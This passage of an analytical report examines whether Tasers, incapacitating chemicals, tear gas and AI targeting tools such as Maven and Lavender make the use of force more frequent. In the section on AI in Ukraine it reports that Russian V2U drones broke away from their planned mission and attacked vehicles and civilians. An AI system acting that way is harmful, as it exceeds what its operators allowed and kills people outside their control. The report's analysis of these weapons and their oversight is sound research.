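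Evidence from real policing is weaker because shootings are rare. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, a 74 percent rise. Changes in crime or the drug trade could explain some of it. From 2005 to 2007, its officers used firearms only 13 times, too few to show whether Tasers made a difference. Another study compared agencies that adopted Tasers with agencies that did not and found no significant effect on firearm use, but it included only about 100 firearm incidents.

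Chicago's 733 firearm incidents allow a better but still imprecise test. For the first period, the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about a sixth in patrol officers' firearm incidents, but for the second it allows anything from a fall of nearly nine-tenths to a rise of about a quarter. Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, again found a large increase in Taser use and no decrease in firearm use. These results make it unlikely that the 2010 rollout quickly prevented many shootings, but Tasers may have prevented some later.

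Officers can describe specific shootings they think a Taser prevented. Sierra-Arévalo spent about 1,020 hours with three urban police departments between 2014 and 2018 and recorded 108 interviews. One officer had his finger on the trigger as a man with schizophrenia reached under his shirt. The officer's partner fired a Taser, and the man turned out to be reaching for a wallet.

Stories like this do not prove that the officer would have fired without the Taser. Another officer in the same study had no Taser when an 18-year-old picked up a knife and shouted at him to shoot. The officer thought he would have to, but the young man's sister calmed her brother down and he put the knife away. Officers remember the shootings they think a Taser prevented, and may overestimate how many would have happened.

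A Taser can also make a shooting more likely. APM Reports (2019), an American investigative news team, examined fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017 in which officers had also used a Taser. In more than 100 of them, the person became more aggressive after officers fired the Taser. Darts can miss or catch in clothing, and the shock has less effect at close range. Some of these people might have attacked anyway, but an officer who relies on a Taser that fails may have less time and distance to do anything except shoot.

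American police killed at least 1,314 people in 2025, according to Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), the first time in six years that the annual number had fallen. If Tasers had replaced shootings on a large scale, killings should have fallen as the weapon spread. They might have been higher without Tasers, but the national figures do not show the dramatic drop that Miami's former chief described.

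Tasers can have replaced very few police shootings in England and Wales. Police there fired at people in only 2 to 13 incidents a year from 2016 to 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025*. In almost every case where they used a Taser, the alternative must therefore have been a baton, spray, a physical struggle or no force at all.

### Why officers reach for the Taser

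Officers and trainers whom Alpert's team interviewed hinted at "lazy cop syndrome", in which officers turn to the Taser too early. Some suspects also complained that officers had fired the Taser quickly, though suspects and officers often gave opposite accounts of the same arrest.

Officers may use Tasers to protect themselves rather than out of laziness. In one of Sierra-Arévalo's departments, three new officers followed a distressed man into a shop and asked him several times for identification, but he didn't show any. Two of them fired Tasers four times in all, but the darts stuck in his coat. The third used pepper spray, and they finally restrained him by hand. When a sergeant asked one officer why he hadn't just grabbed the man, the officer said it "would've put me more at risk". He was trying to protect himself, as he had been trained to, and gave little weight to the danger to the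 man.

Several experienced officers told Sierra-Arévalo that new recruits overuse Tasers. "These kids coming out of the academy love taseing people," one said. This is the opinion of older colleagues in two of the three departments, and older workers often complain about younger ones. But recruits now practise with Tasers from the start, while many veterans learned the job without them.

A Taser does not help an officer identify the right person, either. One rookie was looking for a man called Daniel who was wanted for an assault. He called out the name to a man outside a care home. The man answered and then ran, and the rookie fired his Taser twice and tackled him. The man was a patient at the home with schizophrenia and autism, and Daniel worked there. A veteran colleague said the rookie should have gathered more information before using force.

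### Threats without a shock

Officers often use a Taser without firing it. Its laser sight puts a red dot on the person's chest, and many people give up when they see it. Sierra-Arévalo calls this "hidden" use because it leaves no injuries, marks or spent darts for an investigator to find. Pointing a Taser reduces the force threatened if the officer would otherwise have pointed a pistol, but a fidgeting passenger might have obeyed a polite request without being threatened.

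British police forces count these threats. Northamptonshire Police's *Taser Framework* (2025) recorded 788 incidents of Taser use, in which officers used the red dot 457 times and fired 54 times. Counting only the firings would miss about 93 percent of the incidents. But if most of the people threatened would otherwise have fought the police, the red dot probably prevented injuries.

In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019), Ariel, Lawes and colleagues tested how carrying Tasers affected the use of force by the City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district. From June 2016 to June 2017, they randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Across 5,981 recorded incidents, officers drew their Tasers only nine times and fired them twice. Even so, the Taser carriers used force 48 percent more often than officers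 on the shifts without Tasers, and the unarmed colleagues who worked alongside them used it 19 percent more often.

Nearly all the extra force must have been something other than a Taser shock, such as restraint, handcuffs or spray. Ariel and colleagues blame the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive, and officers then respond with more force. They recommend hiding the Taser from view. They also report that assaults on officers doubled, but only from three to six. If Tasers made no difference, chance would still put at least six of the nine assaults on Taser shifts about a quarter of the time. Officers who carry Tasers may also be more confident about stepping in, which would increase force even if the public behaved no differently.

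PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* reports that the Police Federation, which represents officers, objected that the City force has fewer than 700 officers and an unusual job. That is a good reason not to expect the same 48 percent increase elsewhere. But random assignment makes this the best evidence that issuing Tasers can increase other kinds of force. The University of Cambridge reports no increase in injuries to suspects despite the extra force, and there were five complaints on the Taser shifts, compared with nine on the others.

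### What rules and training change

Police departments vary widely in how much resistance they require before an officer may fire a Taser. In a survey of more than 500 US agencies, most barred officers from using Tasers on people who refused orders without physically resisting. Six in ten allowed it if the person tensed and pulled away from handcuffs, and almost three-quarters if the person fled. Between 2010 and 2016, Baltimore's police could use a Taser when persuasion failed or someone refused to comply, while Tucson's could use one only against someone who was attacking.

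Courts have also tightened the rules. In a 2016 decision that applied in five states, a federal appeals court ruled that police should not use stun guns on people who resist custody but endanger nobody, as Claims Journal's *Five States Affected by Federal Appeals Court Restriction on Police Use* (2016) reports. The case concerned Ronald Armstrong, a mentally ill man in North Carolina who clung to a signpost to avoid being taken to hospital. Police shocked him five times, and he died minutes later.

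*Evaluating the 4th Circuit's decision to limit officer use of Tasers* (Boehme, Martin and Kaminski, 2022) found that after the ruling, officers fired Tasers and threatened people with them less often. Suspect injuries also fell, although many people had expected officers to turn to batons and fists. This suggests that many of the earlier Taser uses were unnecessary. But officers also threatened people with guns more often, so some were replacing the Taser with a more dangerous weapon.

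Those gun threats may sometimes end in shootings. Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck used a form of difference-in-differences to compare states as appeals courts changed their position on Tasers. Police shot and killed more people after courts became stricter, according to UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024). A research brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2023) reports a similar trade-off in departments' own rules. Stricter Taser rules were associated with less Taser use but no clear change in the number of suspects injured, and departments with looser rules on force in general had fewer fatal shootings.

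This is the best evidence that Tasers do replace some shootings, and it is hard to reconcile with Chicago's results. Both findings may be right, because taking Tasers away doesn't necessarily undo the effects of introducing them. Officers who have relied on Tasers for years may be out of practice at talking and wrestling, and so reach for a gun. The court rulings might also have coincided with other regional changes that made shootings more common. If the effect is real, a rule that bars Tasers against mild resistance needs to leave officers confident that they can still use them against someone dangerous.

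The number of officers who carry Tasers may matter as well as the rules. Podratsky studied 18 large US departments from 2000 to 2019 and found that issuing Tasers to a select group of officers cut police injuries from unarmed assaults by 38 percent. When departments issued them to every patrol officer, the reduction disappeared. The figures cover only officers' injuries, but they raise the possibility that Tasers work best when only a few experienced officers carry them.

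Training can reduce force without taking any weapon away. *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024) tested a conflict-management course in an English police force. Groups of officers took the course at randomly chosen times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. King's College London's *Police use of force study finds significant reductions through new training* reports that the trained officers used less force and were no more likely to be harmed. The course did not target Tasers specifically, but it taught the skills that officers may lose when they rely on Tasers.

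### From police officers to governments

Both the Chicago officers and the military officers in Lin-Greenberg's surveys were more willing to use force when it put them or their own side at less risk. Rules also affected the use of force in both settings. Chicago's Taser use fell by half after the retraining, and the number of US strikes rose and fell with presidents' approval rules.

The share of uses that add to force, rather than replace it, could easily be higher for governments than for police. Officers have to arrest people who resist, so they would use some force even without Tasers, and a Taser can replace part of it. A government can usually decide not to strike a distant militant. But it also has days or weeks to consult lawyers and allies, while a police officer may have seconds.

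Police can also replace force with a threat more easily than drone operators can. Someone with a Taser's red dot on his chest can put his hands up, and once he is in handcuffs the officer has no reason to fire, but a militant watched by a drone usually has nobody to surrender to. Police officers also answer to courts, which can restrict Tasers across several states with one ruling. American judges have generally declined to review strikes abroad, and a new president can discard the previous one's rules for them.

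## Why did states restrict chemicals meant to incapacitate rather than kill?

Some governments have wanted a weapon that, unlike a Taser, could stop everyone in a building at once, including hostage-takers with explosives. They have looked to incapacitating chemical agents, drugs that act mainly on the central nervous system to sedate or disable people, who are supposed to recover afterwards. In December 2021 a large majority of voting states agreed that police may not use such chemicals as an aerosol (fine particles or droplets in the air). The only well-documented use in a large police or counterterrorist operation was in Moscow in 2002.

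### How the Convention defines a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on what its holder intends to do with it, so the ban covers far more than a list of well-known poisons.

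The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (December 2021) quotes the main definitions in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A toxic chemical is one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" through its chemical action on life processes. A drug that puts someone to sleep for an hour therefore counts, even if the person recovers fully. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the Convention does not prohibit, such as medicine, farming or industry. A hospital may stock an anaesthetic for surgery, but the same drug becomes a chemical weapon if an army buys it to fill shells. The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose, so a small clinic would struggle to justify holding enough anaesthetic to sedate a city.

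One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and lawyers have argued for years about the word "including". The word implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and a common explanation for the wording is that some countries execute prisoners by lethal injection. On a broad reading, police may use any toxic chemical in suitable types and quantities, while on a narrow reading the only chemicals they may use to control people are riot control agents such as tear gas. Germany and Switzerland declared in 2013 that their laws followed the narrow reading.

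Under a separate rule, police may use riot control agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. To qualify as a riot control agent, a chemical must have only brief effects and must not appear on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. A government may therefore fire tear gas at its own protesters but not at enemy soldiers in battle, even though its army may lawfully shoot those soldiers.

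States restricted even tear gas in war, despite the limited harm it does, because soldiers under attack cannot easily tell one gas from another and their commanders may respond with something worse. French troops used tear gas grenades in 1914, and the German army was using chlorine by April 1915. Germany had its own reasons for turning to chlorine, so it would be too simple to blame the French grenades, but the sequence made negotiators wary of allowing any gas on a battlefield.

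### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002 about 40 armed Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. They held about 900 hostages and had guns and explosives. On 26 October Russian special forces released a secret chemical into the building, then stormed it while the people inside lay sedated. In *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, a 2024 submission to the OPCW, University of Bradford researchers Crowley and Dando report that the chemical probably consisted of derivatives of the anaesthetic fentanyl. It killed more than 120 hostages and left many others with long-term health problems.

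A few days later, Russia's health minister said that the chemical could not in itself be called lethal, and blamed the deaths on the hostages' condition after three days with little food, water or movement. Survivors and human rights groups blamed the rescue. Officials had not told the medical crews which chemical had been used, there were too few ambulances close by, and rescuers left unconscious people lying on their backs, where they could choke. The European Court of Human Rights largely accepted this criticism in 2011. It ruled that the danger of a mass explosion could justify using the gas, but that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and running the rescue badly and had failed to investigate properly.

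If the court was right, better care would have saved many of the dead, and the chemical did not have to kill as many people as it did. However, a rescue is harder to prepare when the assault must be kept secret. Sending hundreds of ambulances to the theatre and briefing their crews would have risked warning the separatists. A drug that is fairly safe only when doctors are standing by is therefore much less safe when soldiers use it in a surprise assault.

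Whether the chemical saved lives overall depends on what Russia would have done without it. Roughly 13 percent of the hostages in the theatre died. In September 2004, Russian forces stormed a school in Beslan without such a chemical, and more than 330 of the over 1,100 hostages and would-be rescuers died. That assault began in confusion after explosions inside the school, and the soldiers used heavy weapons, so its death toll is closer to a worst case than to a fair estimate of how many people would have died in a planned assault on the theatre without the chemical.

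The government could also have kept talking. In 1995 Chechen fighters took more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in Budyonnovsk. Russian troops tried and failed to take the building, and the prime minister then negotiated the hostages' release in return for letting the fighters go. Talks with such a group could therefore succeed, but Russian leaders had also been ready to storm a building full of hostages without a chemical. In Moscow the chemical probably replaced a bloodier assault, although it may also have led to an earlier one.

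The chemical was supposed to make killing unnecessary, but it made it easier for the special forces to kill the separatists. They shot all of them, including those who were already unconscious. Russian officials feared that someone might wake up and set off the explosives. But under the rules that normally govern policing, officers may not kill a person who no longer poses a threat, and soldiers who can reach an unconscious man can usually disarm and handcuff him.

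### Arguments for and against incapacitants

Supporters of incapacitating chemical agents want them for extreme cases in which police must disable one person or a whole group at once and cannot shoot without killing bystanders. Some would also use them in military operations where fighters mix with civilians. The Russian Federation argued in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) that when counterterrorist forces must stop someone's actions immediately, no alternative to an inhaled chemical is both rapid and reversible.

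The medical objection is that no known drug reliably incapacitates people without killing some of them. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured amount and watches that patient's breathing. Soldiers outside a theatre cannot do this for 900 people of different ages and states of health. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, concluded that these chemicals can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols because they spread unevenly, people respond differently and the effect must come quickly. A dose that knocks out a guard before he can detonate a bomb may kill a frail hostage a few seats away. The British Medical Association concluded in 2007 that it would remain almost impossible to get "the right agent to the right people in the right dose".

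That objection could weaken as pharmacology improves, but others would remain even if someone invented a perfectly safe drug. Torturers, interrogators and criminals could use it. Crowley and Dando also expect it to spread within each state that adopts it, from an elite counterterrorist unit to ordinary police and then to the army. Tasers spread in a similar way within the Chicago police, which first gave them only to sergeants and training officers, but no one has documented this happening with incapacitating chemicals.

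A police programme can also serve as cover for a military one, since both need the same chemistry and much of the same equipment. In OPCW's *Joint Statement by the Delegations* (2020), 29 states warned that governments might develop an offensive capability "under the guise" of law enforcement. An earlier article by Crowley and Dando named China, Israel and Russia as countries that had acquired or developed incapacitating chemical weapons since 1997, and listed research of unclear purpose in other countries. Scientists study the same drugs for medicine and for defence against chemical attack, so publications alone rarely show what a government intends.

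Russia made much the same accusation against the West. Its 2021 paper cited a 2000 study at Pennsylvania State University of sedatives and other drugs as possible "non-lethal" weapons, and a 2018 US patent on bullets loaded with incapacitating substances. The United States has said since 2013 that it does not develop, produce, stockpile or use incapacitating chemicals, and one patent is poor evidence of a government programme. But the exchange shows how easily the law enforcement exemption can create suspicion, even between states that both claim to obey the treaty.

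### Tear gas alongside lethal force

Critics also warn that armies would use incapacitating chemicals to make their other weapons deadlier. Tear gas is the best test of this warning, because armies have used it far more often than sedatives.

When reporters revealed in March 1965 that US and South Vietnamese forces had been using riot control agents, American officials described them as a humane way to deal with guerrillas who hid among civilians. This was sometimes true. That September, a Marine commander used tear gas instead of the usual explosives to clear tunnels where women and children were sheltering.

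But within about a year, US forces were also dropping tear gas on enemy positions shortly before bombing or shelling them, to drive soldiers out of their bunkers. The purpose of using gas had changed from sparing people to exposing them to attack. By the end of the decade, US forces had used thousands of tonnes. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the existing ban on chemical warfare covered every toxic chemical agent, including those that only irritate. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, but kept exceptions for defensive uses to save lives, such as rescuing downed pilots or responding to attackers who use civilians as a screen.

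The use of gas in Vietnam shows that counting harm weapon by weapon can be misleading. Suppose 100 gas grenades seriously injure nobody but drive 40 soldiers from their bunkers, and shellfire then kills ten of them. A tally by weapon would attribute all ten deaths to the shells, even though some of those soldiers would have survived if they had stayed in their bunkers.

There is now a similar dispute over Ukraine. On 20 September 2024, five Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. The soldier who went to look noticed a pungent smell, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. Two days later, Ukrainian investigators collected the object, a small metal grenade. OPCW (2024) examined the samples and Ukrainian records and interviewed witnesses. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in both the grenade and the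 soil beside it.

Ukraine had taken the samples itself, so the OPCW team had to verify the seals, the dates and locations recorded in the video files, and messages on soldiers' phones before it could trust them. The finding is solid, but it does not identify who dropped the grenade. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, OPCW staff later explained that their task was never to establish where the grenades came from. Some delegations questioned the team's methods, which the director-general defended in his *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024).

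The following February, OPCW (2025) announced a second report, which also confirmed CS, this time in samples Ukraine had collected after three reported incidents in October 2024. A third report followed in June 2025.

The OPCW's first report establishes that someone used tear gas on the front line, but not why, since the published accounts from Illinka do not mention an attack on men leaving the trench. Evidence of the purpose comes from Ukrainian and Western officials. Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons* describes drones dropping gas grenades into trenches and dugouts to force soldiers into the open, where other drones or artillery can hit them. Western intelligence services reported the same tactic, according to Reuters. If these accounts are right, the tactic repeats the pattern from Vietnam, with drones in place of helicopters. Russia denies using illegal munitions.

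The practice appears to be growing, according to Ukraine's own figures. Its military had counted more than 4,600 gas attacks by late 2024, an average of about 140 a month since the full-scale invasion began. By November 2026 its total had passed 14,000, which implies nearly 400 a month over those two years. The monthly figure had already reached 323 in November 2024, so most of the rise in the monthly rate came before that date. The two totals may not count exactly the same things, and the OPCW has confirmed CS in only a handful of these incidents.

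### The 2021 decision, paragraph by paragraph

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the campaign to close the gap that Moscow had exposed. Supporters submitted a draft to the OPCW's Executive Council in October 2019. It had 32 sponsors by early 2021 and 52 when the annual conference of member states adopted it on 1 December 2021. Its formal title uses the word "understanding" because its sponsors maintained that it explained the existing treaty and did not add to it.

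The conference's main ruling, in paragraph 1, is that the aerosolised use of "CNS-acting chemicals", the treaty body's term for incapacitating agents, is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Under the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon, a toxic chemical is exempt from the ban only if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. Because policing no longer counts as one for sedative aerosols, a police force that stocks them for use on people is holding chemical weapons.

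In paragraph 2, the states noted that the decision does not affect other permitted uses. Hospitals can still use anaesthetics, including inhaled ones, and drug companies can still develop them.

In paragraph 3, the conference asked the director-general to have the Scientific Advisory Board keep reviewing these chemicals, because the ruling reflects current knowledge. The board must report on them at least before each Review Conference, where members examine how the treaty is working. The 29 states had already said in 2020 that their proposal did not rule out future advances. If someone developed a safe agent, governments would have a formal occasion to reopen the question.

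Paragraph 4 extends the reasoning to equipment. The states noted that munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or other harm by releasing these aerosols are chemical weapons, and that using them would break the treaty. Crowley and Dando conclude that any state owning such devices must declare and destroy them.

The conference did not define a CNS-acting chemical or list any examples. Its decision covers aerosols, but not the same drugs delivered as a gas or by dart, or chemicals that disable people by acting on other parts of the body. The words "specifically designed" may exclude general-purpose equipment. The decision also does not mention Moscow, and its sponsors had said that they did not intend to "reconsider past activities", which presumably made it easier for cautious governments to vote yes.

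| Chemical | Use by police | Use as a method of warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Riot control agent, such as tear gas | Allowed in suitable types and quantities | Banned |
| Incapacitating chemical agent as an aerosol | Barred since 2021, though Russia, China and Iran reject the decision | Banned |
| Incapacitating chemical agent in another form, such as a dart | Disputed | Banned |

### The vote and Russia's objections

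The conference adopted the decision by 85 votes to 10, with China, Iran and Russia among those opposed. Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*, a summary of the meeting for a network of non-governmental groups, explains that decisions of substance need two-thirds of the members present and voting, so 64 of the 95 votes cast for or against would have been enough. But the 85 in favour were less than half of the 193 members, and the 98 that voted neither way abstained, stayed away or could not vote. Several governments abstained from votes at that conference because they thought it should act only by consensus, so an abstention doesn't necessarily mean that a government wanted to keep the option of using incapacitants.

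China, Iran, Russia and Syria declared that the decision was "an ultra vires act", beyond the conference's legal powers, and could not change any state's obligations. Syria had lost its vote that April because it had not answered questions about its own chemical weapons.

Russia's objection about definitions is partly right. Russia argued in a 2021 paper that almost any chemical that affects the body also involves the central nervous system, so nobody could tell which ones the decision covered. This exaggerates the difficulty, because the Scientific Advisory Board had distinguished chemicals that act *primarily* on the central nervous system from irritants such as tear gas. But Crowley and Dando, who strongly support the decision, also want the OPCW to define the covered chemicals and publish a list of examples. Russia warned that without such a list, states could accuse one another at will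 and use the accusations to justify sanctions.

It also warned of damage to medicine and industry, a concern that paragraph 2 largely addresses. Another argument was that each state has the sovereign right to decide what counts as law enforcement. In that case, a government could exempt almost any chemical by describing its use as policing, and the ban would have very little effect.

Whether the decision created new legal obligations is harder to settle. Supporters held that it did not, and South Korea's delegate said that use likely to cause permanent harm or death had never fitted the exemption. OPCW (2021) also presented the decision as a clarification. Yet a state that sincerely read the exemption broadly would have had to change its plans. Russia thought that such a change required a formal amendment and proposed a five-step process, starting with cleaning up the list of riot control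 agents. The Scientific Advisory Board had found that only 17 of the 59 chemicals on that list met the treaty's definition.

The process would have ended with a vote on the amendment, which any single member could block by voting against it. Russia was therefore asking its opponents to give up a procedure they could win for one in which it held a veto. Its position had also changed. In 2018 it told the OPCW that the Convention did not regulate the use of these aerosols for law enforcement. In 2021 it complained that Western work on incapacitants for policing contradicted the Convention because such chemicals fall under the definition of chemical weapons. It is hard to see how the treaty could restrict research on these chemicals but allow Russian special forces to use them.

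### From the decision to November 2026

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has kept discussing CNS-acting chemicals without doing much about them. In 2022 it was still considering them (OPCW, 2022) and recommended a temporary working group to study them. OPCW (2024) still listed the group only as a future topic. By April 2025 the board was suggesting a workshop before the next Review Conference (OPCW, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session*, 2025). The OPCW can move faster when it wants to. The board recommended a working group on AI in 2024, and the group started work on 1 January 2025.

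CBW Magazine (2025) reported that Ukraine asked the OPCW's governing body in July 2025 for an investigation that could assign blame, after Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they had evidence of widespread Russian use of illegal chemical weapons. In July 2026 Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that Ukrainian forces had used munitions filled with chloropicrin, a toxic irritant, on two dates that year, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026).

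The dispute took up much of the conference of member states that met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. Ukraine circulated a 79-page report on the Illinka incident that blamed Russian troops. Russia replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals in the war, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters story. They also asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, more than two years after the grenade landed in the trench. Tarabrin called Ukraine's 14,000 cases "mythical", according to Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti (2026).

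### A falling threshold, or only the fear of one?

There is little evidence that incapacitating chemical agents have lowered the threshold for using force. If they had, police should by now be using sedatives in smaller sieges or against people who barely resist, as some officers came to use Tasers. Nobody has documented such a trend. The single large case, in Moscow, was an extreme emergency, with armed captors and hundreds of lives at risk.

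The 2021 decision cannot explain this restraint, because it came 19 years after the siege. The deaths of more than 120 hostages may have discouraged imitators more than any legal text did. Police may have had little need for such a weapon, since negotiators or marksmen end most sieges. Governments could also be doing more in secret than the public record shows.

The history of tear gas provides firmer evidence of drift. In Vietnam, officials introduced it to spare civilians, but it became a routine aid to bombing. If Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, Russia's army uses gas hundreds of times a month. These cases show a falling threshold for using chemicals, but not for using force, because the soldiers were already free to kill each other. Where the gas drove men into the line of fire, it raised total harm by making lethal weapons more effective, which is a different danger from using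 force where there would otherwise have been none.

The states that voted for the decision acted mostly on a fear, supported by one disaster and by what had happened with a milder chemical. There was a case for acting early, because once police forces and armies have stocks, trained units and suppliers, a ban means persuading governments to give something up. Few states had reached that point with incapacitants in 2021. By contrast, dozens of states had bought armed drones before governments had agreed on any comparable limits. This is partly why the Convention often comes up as a possible model for rules on AI weapons.

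Restricting these chemicals early could mean that hostages die in a future siege when a safer drug might have saved them. That risk looks small at present because no such drug exists, and paragraph 3 requires the OPCW's scientists to report if that changes.

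## Does AI make military strikes more precise, and does it make them more frequent?

In most of the drone strikes described so far, people found the target, decided how much it mattered and aimed the missile. Armies now use AI for parts of each of these tasks. AI that steers a weapon in the last seconds of flight makes it more precise. AI that finds targets affects whether they are identified correctly, while AI that ranks targets or speeds up their approval mainly affects how many strikes an army can carry out.

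The clearest gains in precision come from Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone carries software that recognises 64 categories of Russian military equipment and can attack after the drone loses its signal, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's website Vision of Humanity. The drone can therefore hit a vehicle that jamming would once have made it miss. But the same kind of software can also choose the target. In May 2025 seven Russian V2U drones, which need no link to an operator once airborne, reportedly broke away from their planned mission and attacked vehicles and civilians.

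The best-known software for finding targets began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, credits Maven with improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors. The group also warns that such software can fail unexpectedly in unfamiliar places. For example, a model trained on aerial images of Houston would do poorly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different.

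The Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir built from this project, now supports decisions across whole campaigns. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages in one picture of the battlefield. An officer can select a target, see which unit is best placed to hit it and choose a plan of attack. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's language model Claude, so commanders could also ask for ranked lists of targets, such as radar stations in order of importance. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier.) After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

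There is direct evidence that AI targeting saves time and staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. There is much less evidence that AI targeting helps armies tell fighters from civilians.

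### Why accurate software can produce a mostly wrong list

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are fighters. An army's software flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 fighters and 4,950 of the other 99,000 people, so about 85 percent of the people it flags are not fighters. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that it classifies about 95 percent of the population correctly.

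The software makes so many errors because fighters are rare in this population. At a barracks where 900 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same software would flag 810 fighters and five others. A good result on a military base is therefore weak evidence of how the software will perform in a city.

An army can also choose how strong the evidence must be before the software flags someone. A stricter setting spares civilians but misses more fighters.

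| Setting | Fighters flagged (of 1,000) | Others wrongly flagged (of 99,000) | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Medium | 700 | 990 | 41% |
| Strict | 400 | 99 | 80% |

Whoever chooses the software's confidence setting decides how sure the army must be before it considers killing someone. Journalists and members of Congress could argue about Obama's "near certainty" standard because it was public, but only a few officers may know the software's setting.

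People can improve the list if they check each name properly. If reviewers of the loose list removed nine in ten of the wrong names and one in ten of the right ones, 810 fighters and 495 others would remain. The list would be far more accurate than before, but nearly four in ten names would still be wrong.

### Gaza and the 20-second check

The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported in 2024 that Israel's army had used two such systems in Gaza. The Gospel suggested buildings and other physical targets, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 at one point, mostly men of military age. Officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name and checked little more than whether the target was male.

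At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour a name, the reviews would take 18 officers a year. Checking that a target is male would also catch few errors in a list that already consists mostly of men.

The Israeli military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders were responsible for any lowering of the standard, and the software let them apply that standard to thousands of people at once. No public count shows how many of the 37,000 were militants, so outsiders cannot calculate the error rate.

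The dispute is partly about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

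That is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a survey of about 12 minutes, not working through thousands of names in a war. Earlier research found that people make more of these errors when the software is consistently accurate, because they get out of the habit of doubting it. More accurate software could therefore weaken the human check.

Distrusting a computer can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

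### How more targets can mean more strikes

An air force can attack only as many targets as its staff can find and check. Suppose its aircraft could carry out 200 strikes a day but its analysts can prepare only 50 targets. If new software lets the analysts prepare 400, the air force can quadruple its strikes to 200 a day, the most its aircraft can carry out. This increase requires no new government decision to go to war, and each target may still meet the same written standard. At that rate, total civilian casualties per day will rise unless casualties per strike fall by at least three-quarters.

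Targeting software could lower a commander's threshold for using force even if it doesn't make strikes safer for the people who order them, so the problem differs from the moral hazard that critics see in drones. An air force that can hit only 50 of 200 listed targets will normally choose the most important ones, so the other 150 are likely to matter less. Once it can hit all 200, the commander no longer needs a reason to strike those 150 beyond their being on the list.

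Faster strikes could also shorten a war. If the air force in the example won in a quarter of the time, it would strike no more targets in total. US officials say Maven's speed helped disable Iran's forces and stop them from recovering.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to Vision of Humanity, and had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an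 essay in Foreign Policy In Focus.

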